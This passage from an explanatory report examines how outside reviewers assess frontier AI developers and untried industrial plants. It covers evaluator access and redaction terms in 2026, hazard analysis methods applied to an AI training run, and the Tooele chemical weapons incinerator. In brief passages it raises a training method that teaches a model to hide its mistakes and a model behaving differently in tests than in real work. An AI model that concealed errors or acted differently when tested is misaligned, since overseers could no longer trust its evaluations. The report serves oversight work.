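None of this solves the problem of a trade secret that is itself evidence of danger. Suppose a training method makes a model learn faster but also teaches it to hide its mistakes. Readers have as good a reason to know about the method as the developer has to keep it secret. The best available answer is probably for reviewers to examine the method and publish their conclusion without the details, though readers then have to trust the reviewers.

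### The terms that AI developers agreed to in 2026

METR's terms improved considerably during 2026, from a low starting point. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's agent monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that OpenAI received a 61-page report but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose that it had done so.

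OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face breach and removed non-public information, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays a Reuters report. The researchers said the main conclusions had not changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but tone and emphasis affect how seriously readers take a finding.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that reviewers should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But The Indian Express reports that, according to Reuters' sources, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted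 to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares both companies' terms with those METR had proposed on 14 October. A dash means that a brief search found no published term.

| Arrangement | Access | Interviews | Publication | Right to describe what is missing |
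|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | – | Needs Anthropic's approval | – |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than the first tier | – | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can redact | Can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can redact narrow categories | Can publicly challenge redactions without revealing the content |
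| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Agreed claims, models and periods | OpenAI selects the staff; Apollo can suggest names | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can remove confidential evidence | Can explain how redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | – | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings | – |
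| OpenAI and METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, within which METR sets its own priorities; a second assessment covers monitoring | – | – | – |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's safety tests after training and, in 2027, how it uses them in release decisions | – | – | – |
| METR's October proposal | Openness about limits on access | In private | Timely | Openness about redactions |

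The same search found no published term on whether either developer can veto individual team members.

Anthropic's third tier gives the widest access in the table. Six METR employees have company laptops, offices and internal tools. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes much the same categories as grounds for redaction. The difference matters because a reviewer has to see a secret to judge whether it affects the conclusion. If METR can't see the architecture, its access may exceed AAL-2 in other ways but falls short of AAL-3, which requires full access to every model.

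Anthropic compared the arrangement with the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison somewhat overstates the reviewers' independence, because a bank doesn't choose its regulator. In comments collected by Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Large banks have whole teams of examiners, he noted, and six people with an employee's access also face an employee's volume of documents. His objection is a good reason to limit the scope of a review, but not to refuse access.

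Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that a team of six will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo itself because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo may struggle to check whether OpenAI keeps that promise, since it can't see what OpenAI has withheld. It would help if a neutral lawyer or engineer could inspect disputed material for both sides.

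Apollo also accepted an unusual rule about conversations with staff. It can't publish information from them unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement (an attestation) or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in August, Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs or OpenAI confirmed it. Otherwise, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to give an attestation and explain how that limited its conclusions.

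The rule is sensible in that engineers can misremember and a casual remark is weak evidence. But interviews are most valuable for things nobody wrote down, and those are the hardest to establish independently. Apollo would presumably have to tell OpenAI what it had heard in order to ask for an attestation, and that might identify the speaker, which is hard to reconcile with METR's request for private interviews. A better rule would let reviewers publish an unconfirmed statement if they label it as such and print the operator's reply beside it.

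Critics found other faults with OpenAI's agreements. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

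Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. On the published terms, he is right about Apollo. Too little is public about the other three assessors to judge how free they are to interview staff or publish. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reported that OpenAI and METR were still discussing the scope of the monitoring assessment.

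### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on staff who feel safe talking to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" and that the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but only verbally and without details. He believes the real reason was his warnings that developers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his account. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations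 and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that other employees would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said an internal investigation had confirmed that the three researchers it dismissed mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The company has not published evidence for this, and Mowshowitz, though critical of OpenAI, accepts that it could have legal and ethical reasons not to.

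Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and parts of both could be true. Korbak's job could have included talking to METR, and he could still have told METR something that OpenAI's rules prohibited him from sharing. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with outside assessors. This had not happened by mid-November, when OpenAI signed its new agreement with METR.

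The researchers wrote to OpenAI's leadership asking the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Reviewers of any facility should ask for similar rules before their first interview. These should set out in writing what staff may disclose and to whom, and should protect anyone who follows them from punishment. Reviewers should also count the people who decline to speak to them, although they can't assume that fear is the reason.

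## Finding the ways the facility could fail

Once reviewers have access, they can start to list the ways the facility could cause harm. With no accident record, they have only the design, any pilot results and their own imagination to work from. An unguided discussion tends to dwell on whatever the reviewers have seen or read about recently. Engineers have developed several methods for examining a whole plant in order, including the parts nobody is worried about.

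Reviewers should draw up their own list of hazards before they read the operator's. Reading the operator's list first makes it hard to think independently, and comparing the two lists then reveals little.

### Searching part by part

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team from several disciplines divides the plant into small sections and writes down what each section should do. The team then combines guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "too early", with quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure to describe departures from the design. For each departure, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what would prevent the harm. Chemical companies use the method worldwide, according to *Risk Assessment for Industrial Accident Prevention* (2023), a survey of methods by the UN Economic Commission for Europe.

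In the pipe that feeds oxidiser into the propellant plant's mixing vessel, "more flow" could mean that a valve has stuck open and the batch is heating faster than the cooling system can handle. "Reverse flow" could push half-made propellant back into the oxidiser tank. "Too early" could mean that the oxidiser arrives before the solvent that dilutes it. Many combinations reveal no hazard, which makes the work slow, but a few reveal accidents that nobody had considered. The team produces a table of deviations, their causes and consequences, existing safeguards and unanswered questions.

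Because the team looks for departures from the design, it can miss a danger in the design itself. If the propellant slowly becomes unstable at the intended temperature, the team won't discover this by considering "more" and "less" temperature. This is a bigger weakness at a first-of-a-kind facility, where nobody has years of experience with the process running as intended. The team also examines one section at a time, so it may overlook an accident that happens only when several sections deviate slightly at once.

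Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with components. The team lists every pump, valve and sensor, writes down each way it could fail (stuck open, stuck closed, reads low) and traces the effect on the rest of the plant. This is a good way to find single points of failure. But UNECE warns that nobody may yet have practical experience of how a new system fails. The team can also miss accidents in which every component works as specified.

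Many teams score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number". Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) object in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that the scores are only ranks, so an 8 isn't twice as bad as a 4 and the product has no clear meaning. A failure scored 3, 8 and 8 gets 192, and so does one scored 8, 3 and 8, although the second would do far more damage. Adding one point of severity raises the first to 256 but the second only to 216. Reviewers should look at the three scores separately and question any operator who dismissed a severe failure because its product fell below a cut-off.

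### Working backwards from the harm

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts from an unwanted outcome and works back to its causes. An explosion in the mixing vessel might happen only if the batch overheats and an emergency valve fails to drop it into a tank of water. The batch overheats if the cooling pump stops or a worker adds too much oxidiser. The valve stays shut if it sticks or the temperature sensor reads low. The analyst draws these causes as "and" and "or" branches and reads off the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the explosion. This tree has four, and each consists of two failures, such as a stopped pump and a stuck valve.

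Now suppose the analyst notices that the pump and the emergency valve both run on mains power. A power cut would disable both, so it is a cut set on its own. The plant appeared to need two failures for an explosion but needs only one, and the analyst has discovered this without a single probability. (Event trees, which run forward from a starting failure to its possible outcomes, are more useful once the reviewers have probabilities to put in them.)

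The main weakness of a fault tree is that someone has to name the outcome at the top. Even a perfect tree for an explosion does not show how a toxic leak could happen. The branches are also limited to causes that somebody has thought of.

### Commands and missing feedback

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when no part breaks. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what gives commands, and what information comes back: managers direct workers, workers instruct software, and software opens valves. For each command they ask whether harm could follow if:

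- nobody gives it when it is needed;
- somebody gives it when it is dangerous;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or lasts too long.

Finally, they look for reasons why a sensible person or a working computer might do any of these things. A common reason is missing or wrong feedback. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, a light showed that the control system had signalled a relief valve to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it had stuck open and the reactor was losing cooling water. Engineers who listed component failures could have predicted the stuck valve without asking how the operators would know it had stuck.

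The analysis produces a list of unsafe commands and the conditions that would lead to them. Its quality depends on the diagram. If the analysts leave out a contractor who can change settings remotely, they will ask no questions about that contractor. They are also less likely to find a physical effect that nobody commands, such as an unexpected chemical reaction, so the method complements a HAZOP but can't replace it.

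### Ranking effects by importance and understanding

A thorough search can produce hundreds of possible failures, and reviewers rarely have time to study them all. For new reactor designs, US nuclear regulators have used a phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT), in which experts rate each physical effect by how much it matters to safety and how well it is understood.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Next Generation Nuclear Plant Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRTs)* describes a 2007 exercise in which five expert panels examined a plant that existed only as a concept, with several rival designs. The plant was to be a very hot, helium-cooled reactor that would supply electricity and provide heat for a neighbouring hydrogen factory. The panels covered accidents, the movement of radioactive material, metals and insulation, graphite, and the link to the hydrogen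 factory.

The panels defined the problem, their objectives, the equipment and accidents to consider, and a measure of harm, which was ultimately the radiation dose to the public. After studying existing knowledge, each member independently proposed relevant effects, which the panel then discussed. Members rated the importance of each effect as high, medium or low, gave their reasons, and agreed on a joint rating. They rated how well each effect was understood in the same way and documented the results. Experts from the companies designing the reactors supplied information but took no part in rating importance.

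The panels treated an effect as most significant if they rated its importance high but knowledge of it only low or medium. One example was air entering the core after a loss of pressure, which they considered unlikely but capable of doing major damage. The hydrogen panel was less worried about hydrogen, which rises and disperses quickly, than about heavy gases that stay near the ground. Its main concern was oxygen, which the hydrogen factory might release continuously as waste.

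Together, these ratings show where more work could change the reviewers' conclusions. Reviewers can spend little time on unimportant effects. If an effect is important and well understood, they can check the operator's calculation against established knowledge. If it is important but poorly understood, they need to look for partial precedents, ask for experiments or allow for a wide range of outcomes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission planned to use its tables similarly, to set research priorities, decide what test data it needed and guide its review of the designers' safety analyses.

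Experts may rate an effect as unimportant because nobody understands it well enough to see what it could do. Reviewers should therefore ask what evidence supports a low importance rating whenever knowledge of the effect is also rated low.

Ratings also vary between experts. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre scored 34 possible failures on ten-point scales before meeting. For half of the failures, their scores for severity, likelihood or detection differed by more than five points. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* reports a joint exercise by two radiotherapy centres. The failure ranked first at one centre was ranked 15th at the other, largely because the second centre thought it would be easier to detect. That centre did an extra check, so the difference in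 ranking may partly reflect a real difference in risk. Reviewers should publish the spread of individual ratings as well as the agreed one, because an agreed "medium" may hide a split between "high" and "low".

### Worked example: an AI training run

Reviewers can try the same approach on a generic AI training run. They first divide the run into parts and write down what should happen in each, then apply the guide words. The table gives one deviation for each of six parts, but a real study would have many more.

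| Part of the run and its intention | Guide word and deviation | Possible cause | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power stays within the plan | More: the run uses more than planned | Managers extend a promising run without a new approval | The model becomes more capable than its tests and security measures allow for |
| Testing finishes before staff use the model | Too early: internal use begins first | A team treats an unfinished model as exempt from the rule | A model with unknown abilities works on company systems |
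| The test network has no route to the internet | Other than: the network is wrongly configured | An engineer copies settings from another project | A test affects real computers outside the company |
| Staff review every serious alert | Less: they review only some | The number of AI agents grows faster than the monitoring team | Staff learn of a problem days late |
| Training data exclude the test questions | As well as: the data include some of them | A supplier collects material that quotes the tests | Scores no longer show what the model can do with new problems |
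| The scoring system rewards wanted behaviour | Reverse: it rewards unwanted behaviour | A programmer makes a sign error | Training strengthens what it should remove |

Anyone who had read about the Hugging Face breach would probably worry about the test network without being prompted. The extended run and the sign error are easier to overlook, because one starts with an ordinary management decision and the other with an ordinary programming mistake.

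Like most HAZOPs, the table also misses hazards that don't involve a departure from the plan. A run could follow its plan exactly and still produce a model with tendencies nobody intended, so the reviewers should also ask what could go wrong if everything went to plan. An STPA would lead them to ask other questions, such as who can pause the run and whether that person sees the alerts in time.

Next, the reviewers rank the effects behind these deviations by how much each could contribute to serious harm outside the company. A ranking table can cover subjects other than physics. *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Technique (PIRT) Exercise* (Coles, Short and colleagues, 2020) applied the technique to the operating states of a nuclear plant during low power and shutdown. The ratings below are invented, and a real panel might disagree with them.

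| Effect | Importance | Knowledge | What the reviewers do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| How dangerous abilities grow with extra computing power | High | Medium | Compare the developer's past forecasts with what its models could actually do |
| Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in real work | High | Low | Spend the most time here, and look for evidence that doesn't come from tests |
| Whether network settings block outside traffic | High | High | Have a network engineer check the settings, and again after every change |
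| How many alerts one person can review properly | Medium | Medium | Ask for staffing figures and watch a busy shift |
| How the building's cooling copes with a longer run | Low | High | Leave it to the building's engineers |

The wrongly configured network could do as much harm as anything else in the table, but engineers already know how to find such errors by careful inspection. Even a well-run developer, however, may not know how well its tests predict real behaviour. This uncertainty also affects other rows, because the developer relies on tests to tell whether extra computing power has produced a dangerous ability.

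The reviewers would therefore plan much of their remaining work around that one effect. They would ask which earlier models could help them understand it, give wide ranges for any probability that depends on it, and check where the developer's safety argument relies mainly on a test result. If they had ranked the deviations by severity alone, they might have spent those weeks on the network.

### Published uses on frontier AI

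AI developers have published lists of dangers but much less about how they searched for them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that frontier developers did not describe any structured method of hazard analysis in detail. It also found that one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), could identify causes of hazards that an unstructured search might miss.

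The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also develops AI models, explains unusually clearly where its list of hazards comes from. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's description of a hazard repository built from consultations, market data and several databases of AI incidents. NVIDIA says this approach suits a model with well-defined capabilities and a known use. For frontier models, it used its own risk analysis and checked the results against published research. The hazards it names include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. These mostly concern what a finished model could do or help people do, so they would not help much in finding the sign error or the unapproved extension of a run.

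*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar bias at other developers. It finds that many company frameworks concentrate on a model's capabilities and tendencies, and pay less systematic attention to what the model can access and where people use it. Feakins and colleagues add that it is still unclear which hazardous events a developer should look for.

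*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes the engineering methods HAZOP and FMEA in a catalogue of strategies for systems built on language models. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that methods designed for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour can be hard to apply to frontier AI. HAZOP's guide words describe deviations from what is intended, such as the flow through a pipe, and a general-purpose model has no complete list of intended uses. This objection is weaker for a training run, which has a plan, a budget and a schedule of tests. Guide words therefore seem more promising for examining the developer's own work than for covering everything the public might do with the model.

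Incident databases and ready-made lists of AI risks can fill some gaps. However, Ziosi and colleagues note that many databases rely on voluntary reports and may favour incidents that attracted publicity over those that were most likely or severe. They also cite a warning that a neat list of risk categories can look complete when it is not. Reviewers should do their own search first and then check it against such lists, so that the lists are less likely to narrow the search.

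*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adapts the guide words to decisions. It suggests that a decision-maker spend 90 minutes, without automated help, applying "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if" to the system under discussion to find reasons for doubt that nobody has recorded. "Deferred", for instance, could prompt someone to ask what happens if a safety check is a month late. The exercise mainly tests whether the decision-maker understands the system, but reviewers could use it too.

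These publications propose or demonstrate methods, but they do not show how many real failures a team would catch. The better evidence on that comes from chemical plants and hospitals.

### How much a careful team misses

No method can prove that a list of hazards is complete, because there is no full list to compare it with. But researchers can still compare one team's list with another's, or with what later went wrong.

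Between 1998 and 2001, seven European teams analysed the same ammonia store. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, report that the teams had the same documents, visited the site together and shared the answers to their questions. Some worked down from an accident to its causes, while others worked up from individual deviations. Teams that ranked accidents by probability mostly agreed on the order, but ranking by consequences alone could lead to completely different conclusions. Ammonia is one of the most familiar hazardous substances in industry, so reviewers of an untried process have little reason to expect closer agreement.

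For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues held two workshops on a London hospital service for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Each group had five participants, with professional backgrounds matched between the groups. One group used a structured what-if technique, a faster method related to HAZOP, and found 61 risks in two hours. The other used a healthcare version of FMEA and found 72 in six hours. Fewer than half the risks on either list appeared on the other, and neither list overlapped much with the risks identified by earlier investigations and staff interviews. The same facilitators ran both workshops, which if anything should have made the lists more alike.

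Two hospital teams used FMEA to study how staff prescribed, gave and monitored two antibiotics. Shebl and colleagues then compared the teams' predictions with 22 relevant incidents from the hospitals' reporting system and found that the teams had failed to predict nine of them. Seven of the nine were missed doses, the most common type of incident in the sample. A team applying the HAZOP guide word "no" to the step of giving the drug would have identified this failure almost immediately.

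These results may exaggerate how much an experienced review team would miss. The participants in London had never used such methods, and the workshops were short. However, they were studying work that they or their colleagues did every day. Reviewers of a first-of-a-kind facility are likely to be better trained in the methods but know less about the process.

### Comparing lists and deciding when to stop

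The most useful precaution is to have at least two teams search separately, preferably with different methods, and compare their lists only when both have finished. The overlap gives a rough idea of how many hazards both teams missed. If one team finds 40 hazards at the propellant plant, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it found the same share of all the hazards, its 30 are half of the total, which is therefore 60. The teams found 50 different hazards between them, so about ten remain to be found.

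Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. For the London workshops, which had at most about 30 risks in common, it gives an estimate of at least 40 risks that neither group found. That could be too high, because different methods direct people towards different risks. For first-of-a-kind facilities, an estimate that is too low is more worrying. The few available experts often share the same training, so their lists may agree because they have the same blind spots. A large overlap is therefore weak evidence that the combined list is nearly complete, although a small overlap is still good evidence that it is far from complete.

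A review team could also be tested with planted errors. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes such a test for decision-makers, who would have to find two or three substantive mistakes hidden in a plausible analysis without knowing how many there are. A team that misses most of the planted errors has probably missed real ones, but success is less informative because the test includes only errors that someone has already thought of.

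Before they start, reviewers should also set a rule for when to stop searching. A reasonable rule would be to stop after two consecutive sessions that add nothing of high importance, provided each session includes at least one new participant. The new participant matters because a team also stops finding things when it is tired. In practice, time often runs out first. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports that staff in children's hospital care proposed 19 analyses over six months but completed eight, and dropped seven because participants had no time. If a deadline ends the search, the reviewers should say so in their report.

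Reviewers should also list what they deliberately left out. The reactor panels did not consider specific accidents during maintenance, refuelling or the handling of spent fuel, partly because the design was still too vague. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission recorded these omissions so that later reviewers could return to them. One panel excluded molten salt for carrying heat to the hydrogen factory because it thought the option unlikely, but another included it. A reader who saw only the combined table could easily assume both had studied it.

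## Using precedents for parts of the facility

Even when a facility has no reference class, some of its parts usually do. Thousands of factories have run pumps like those in the imaginary propellant plant, and explosives makers know a lot about blast walls. Once reviewers have listed the ways the plant could fail, they can use that experience to assess the familiar parts and spend most of their time on the rest.

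### Borrowing a record

The work has four steps:

1. Split the facility into parts small enough that somebody has run something similar. The sections of a HAZOP will often do.
2. Find a record for each part. Even nature can supply one, as when physicists compared colliders with the cosmic rays that constantly strike the Earth.
3. Write down why the record should apply to this facility, and what would stop it applying.
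4. List everything that still has no precedent, including the effects that the parts could have on one another.

Reviewers can easily skip the third step because they may mistake a failure rate for a fixed property of the equipment. Suppose waterworks records show that a certain pump breaks down once in 50,000 hours (an invented figure). Reviewers can probably use that figure for the motor, which does much the same job whatever liquid the pump moves, but they can't use it for the seals if the oxidiser attacks them and water doesn't. A record applies to the new facility when the same mechanism causes the failure under similar conditions, and when the record keepers counted failures in the same way.

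When reviewers have found records for everything else, they usually still lack records of how the parts interact, because running one part alone doesn't show how it affects the others. Ten parts form 45 pairs, before counting groups of three, so reviewers can't study every combination. They can start with parts that share a power supply, a room or a crew, such as the cooling pump and emergency valve that both ran on mains power. They should also look for any part that could release something another part can't tolerate.

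### How the Tooele incinerator worked

The Tooele Chemical Agent Disposal Facility in Utah stood beside what was once the largest stockpile of chemical weapons in the United States. It destroyed two nerve agents, GB (also called sarin) and VX, and the blister agent mustard. The National Academies' *The Present Baseline System* describes the process. Workers brought munitions from storage in sealed containers and unpacked them by hand. Machines then drained the agent, handling explosive munitions in a room that could withstand a blast, and separated the weapons into three streams:

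- Liquid agent went to an incinerator with two chambers, the first at about 1,480°C. The flow of agent stopped if that chamber fell below about 1,400°C.
- Explosives and rocket propellant went to a rotating kiln. Machines cut or punched their casings first so that they would burn instead of detonating.
- Drained metal parts went to a third furnace, which held them at about 540°C for 15 minutes to destroy any remaining agent.

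Each furnace had its own equipment for cleaning the exhaust gases. Treating the materials separately let the designers suit each furnace to one kind. It also makes a reviewer's work easier, because a furnace that heats scrap metal has more counterparts in ordinary industry than one that must burn whole rockets.

### What the plant on Johnston Atoll could show

Tooele had an unusually good partial precedent because the Army had already built a full-scale plant of the same type on Johnston Island in the Pacific. Between July 1990 and March 1993, the Army tested that plant on 7,490 rockets filled with GB, 13,889 rockets filled with VX, 67 large containers of mustard and 18,949 mustard shells.

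The National Research Council, which ran the National Academies' studies, had a standing committee on the disposal programme called the Stockpile Committee. After the tests, the committee judged that the system could destroy the stockpile safely. The faults found in the tests were probably more useful to Tooele than this verdict. The incinerator's lining wore out sooner than expected, and glassy slag built up until workers had to shut the furnace down and remove the slag. Because of tracking errors, improperly processed munitions went into the furnaces. Some of the mustard agent had turned to gel, so people in protective suits had to do jobs designed for machines.

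Tooele had no working precedent for two of its units. The earlier furnace for packing materials had performed too poorly to burn most of them, and the Army had not shown that the equipment for drying waste brine worked satisfactorily. The National Academies said that Tooele would have to prove that both units worked, or find another way to deal with the waste, before it handled any agent.

Even a perfect test record would have been too short to rule out rare accidents. The four campaigns destroyed 40,395 items. If none had caused a serious accident, the upper 95% confidence limit on the accident rate would still be about one in 13,500 items. Tooele had more than a million munitions to destroy, so that rate would mean over 70 serious accidents. The calculation treats all items as equally dangerous, which they weren't, but it shows why the Army also needed an analysis of how accidents could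 happen.

The Johnston Island plant also could not show much about the surroundings of the Tooele plant in Utah. The National Research Council's *Review of Systemization of the Tooele Chemical Agent Disposal Facility* (1996) lists differences between the two sites in terrain, weather, nearby population and stored weapons. Earthquakes were a greater danger at Tooele, and the designers had cut the volume of agent in its storage tank to about a fifth of that on Johnston Island.

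A proposal to add carbon filters to Tooele's chimney shows that equipment's good record in one use may not apply to another. On Johnston Island, similar filters had cleaned the building's air so well that monitors never detected agent beyond the second of six beds. But furnace gas is hotter and wetter than room air, and the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment and Management at Deseret Chemical Depot* (1997) notes that hazardous waste incinerators did not usually have such filters. The Army therefore ran laboratory tests and designed equipment to dry the gas. The filters also added a new risk, because they could collect traces of agent for months and release them all at once if hot gas reached them.

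### Trials with substitute chemicals

The Army ran the Tooele furnaces on less dangerous chemicals before burning nerve agent in them. Shah (1999) describes trials of the explosives kiln with chlorinated substitutes. In these trials, the plant removed considerably more dust from the exhaust than regulations required. Utah's regulators reviewed the results and then let the operator introduce the nerve agent GB to prepare for trial burns with it.

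The regulators were right to require that second stage. Tests with a substitute can show that a furnace destroys agent only if the substitute is at least as hard to burn. They can also show whether valves, alarms and scrubbers work together, so they are one of the few safe ways to look for interactions. But they can't show how decades-old agent will behave when it has thickened inside a shell.

A trial can also be inconclusive. In January 1997 the operator tested how well the kiln destroyed polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), toxic compounds found in some rocket launch tubes. The results were ambiguous, probably because severe weather had interfered with the sampling, according to the National Academies. The plant did not pass a repeat test until November 1998. Meanwhile it could not process rockets at the full rate, so the operator moved other munitions up in the schedule.

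### The risk assessment

The Army hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to estimate how often accidents would release agent and whom they would harm. SAIC's analysts listed what could go wrong at each step of the process and used fault trees and event trees to calculate the likelihood and consequences. This let them combine records from different places. For example, they took earthquake frequencies from studies of the region and operating experience from Johnston Island.

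The National Research Council's *Evaluation of Chemical Events at Army Chemical Agent Disposal Facilities* (2002) summarises risk estimates published in 1996. The first campaign was due to destroy GB over about nine months, during which disposal would cause an expected 0.00006 public deaths per year. Storing the weapons was much more dangerous, and the first campaign alone would remove two-thirds of that risk. Earthquakes accounted for 82% of the public risk from storage and 97.4% of the risk from disposal. Events inside the plant contributed only 0.8% of the disposal risk.

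Workers faced a much higher risk. The analysts expected 0.13 deaths from agent accidents among about 500 disposal workers over 7.1 years, an annual risk of roughly 4 in 100,000 for each worker.

Reassuringly, most of the calculated public risk came from earthquakes, which have their own historical record, and little came from the unfamiliar process. The plant handled only small amounts of agent at once, so an internal accident would rarely release enough to reach the public. But the figure for internal events could also be low because the analysts overlooked some. They modelled very little human error and left out sabotage.

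Some of the most valuable findings concerned ordinary equipment in an unfamiliar setting. A 50,000-gallon propane tank accounted for about half of the earthquake risk in an early version of the assessment, although it met the design standard for local earthquakes. A strong enough earthquake could break the tank loose and start a fire or explosion that released agent. The Army decided it needed much less propane and cut the contents to under 10,000 gallons, which made the tank harder to dislodge and less destructive if it failed.

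The analysts also found that nobody had studied how molten aluminium, which can explode when it meets water, reacts with nerve agent. Some GB was in aluminium bombs, and calculations suggested that the metal could melt in the furnace while liquid agent remained inside. The Army took these bombs out of the first campaign to allow time for more work. Postponing the part with no precedent was better than guessing a probability for it, and reviewers of other facilities should ask whether the operator can do the same.

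Utah's regulators separately estimated the harm from routine chimney emissions, using adjusted measurements from Johnston Island. The National Research Council thought the greatest uncertainty in that estimate was the amount and composition of Tooele's actual emissions. Reviewers can accept borrowed figures like these at first, provided the operator replaces them with its own measurements once the plant is running.

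### A panel that reviewed the work as it was done

Five experts reviewed SAIC's assessment:

- George Apostolakis, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT who specialised in risk assessment
- Robert Budnitz, a consultant on earthquakes and other external hazards, and a former research director at the US nuclear regulator
- Paul Hedman, a combustion expert at Brigham Young University in Utah
- Gareth Parry, a specialist in human error and in failures with a common cause
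- Richard Prugh, a chemical safety consultant who had spent 30 years at the chemical company DuPont

The panel's members worked under contract with MITRETEK Systems and independently of the project's managers, according to the National Research Council, although the panel still owed its existence to the Army. SAIC's independence was more doubtful, because the company had other work at Tooele. The Stockpile Committee had wanted assessors with no other role in the programme, but it accepted SAIC after the company's analysts showed "a healthy skepticism" towards the Army and its contractors. An impression from interviews is weak evidence of independence, so reviewers elsewhere shouldn't accept it as sufficient.

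The panel first met in November 1994, more than a year before the final assessment came out, and usually met for two days every couple of months. It wrote a report after each meeting, and the Army had to answer each one in writing. From February 1995, a member of the Stockpile Committee sat in on meetings and could question the analysts but gave the panel no guidance.

Early involvement allowed the panel to change the analysis while changes were still cheap. The National Research Council credits it with a significant effect on five things:

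- The analysts dealt more clearly with uncertainty.
- They improved their study of how the propane tank would behave in an earthquake.
- They assumed more realistic behaviour by workers putting on masks after a strong earthquake.
- They calculated the effects of dropping munitions much more convincingly.
- They improved the manual that explained their methods.

The panel still had some technical reservations but was reasonably satisfied that they did not affect the main conclusions. The Stockpile Committee thought the panel's most valuable contribution was to search for omissions. Analysts had assessed many nuclear reactors by then and could check a new reactor study against earlier ones, but this was the first full assessment of a chemical weapons disposal plant at a particular site. In its 1996 report, the National Research Council asked the panel to put even more effort into finding omissions.

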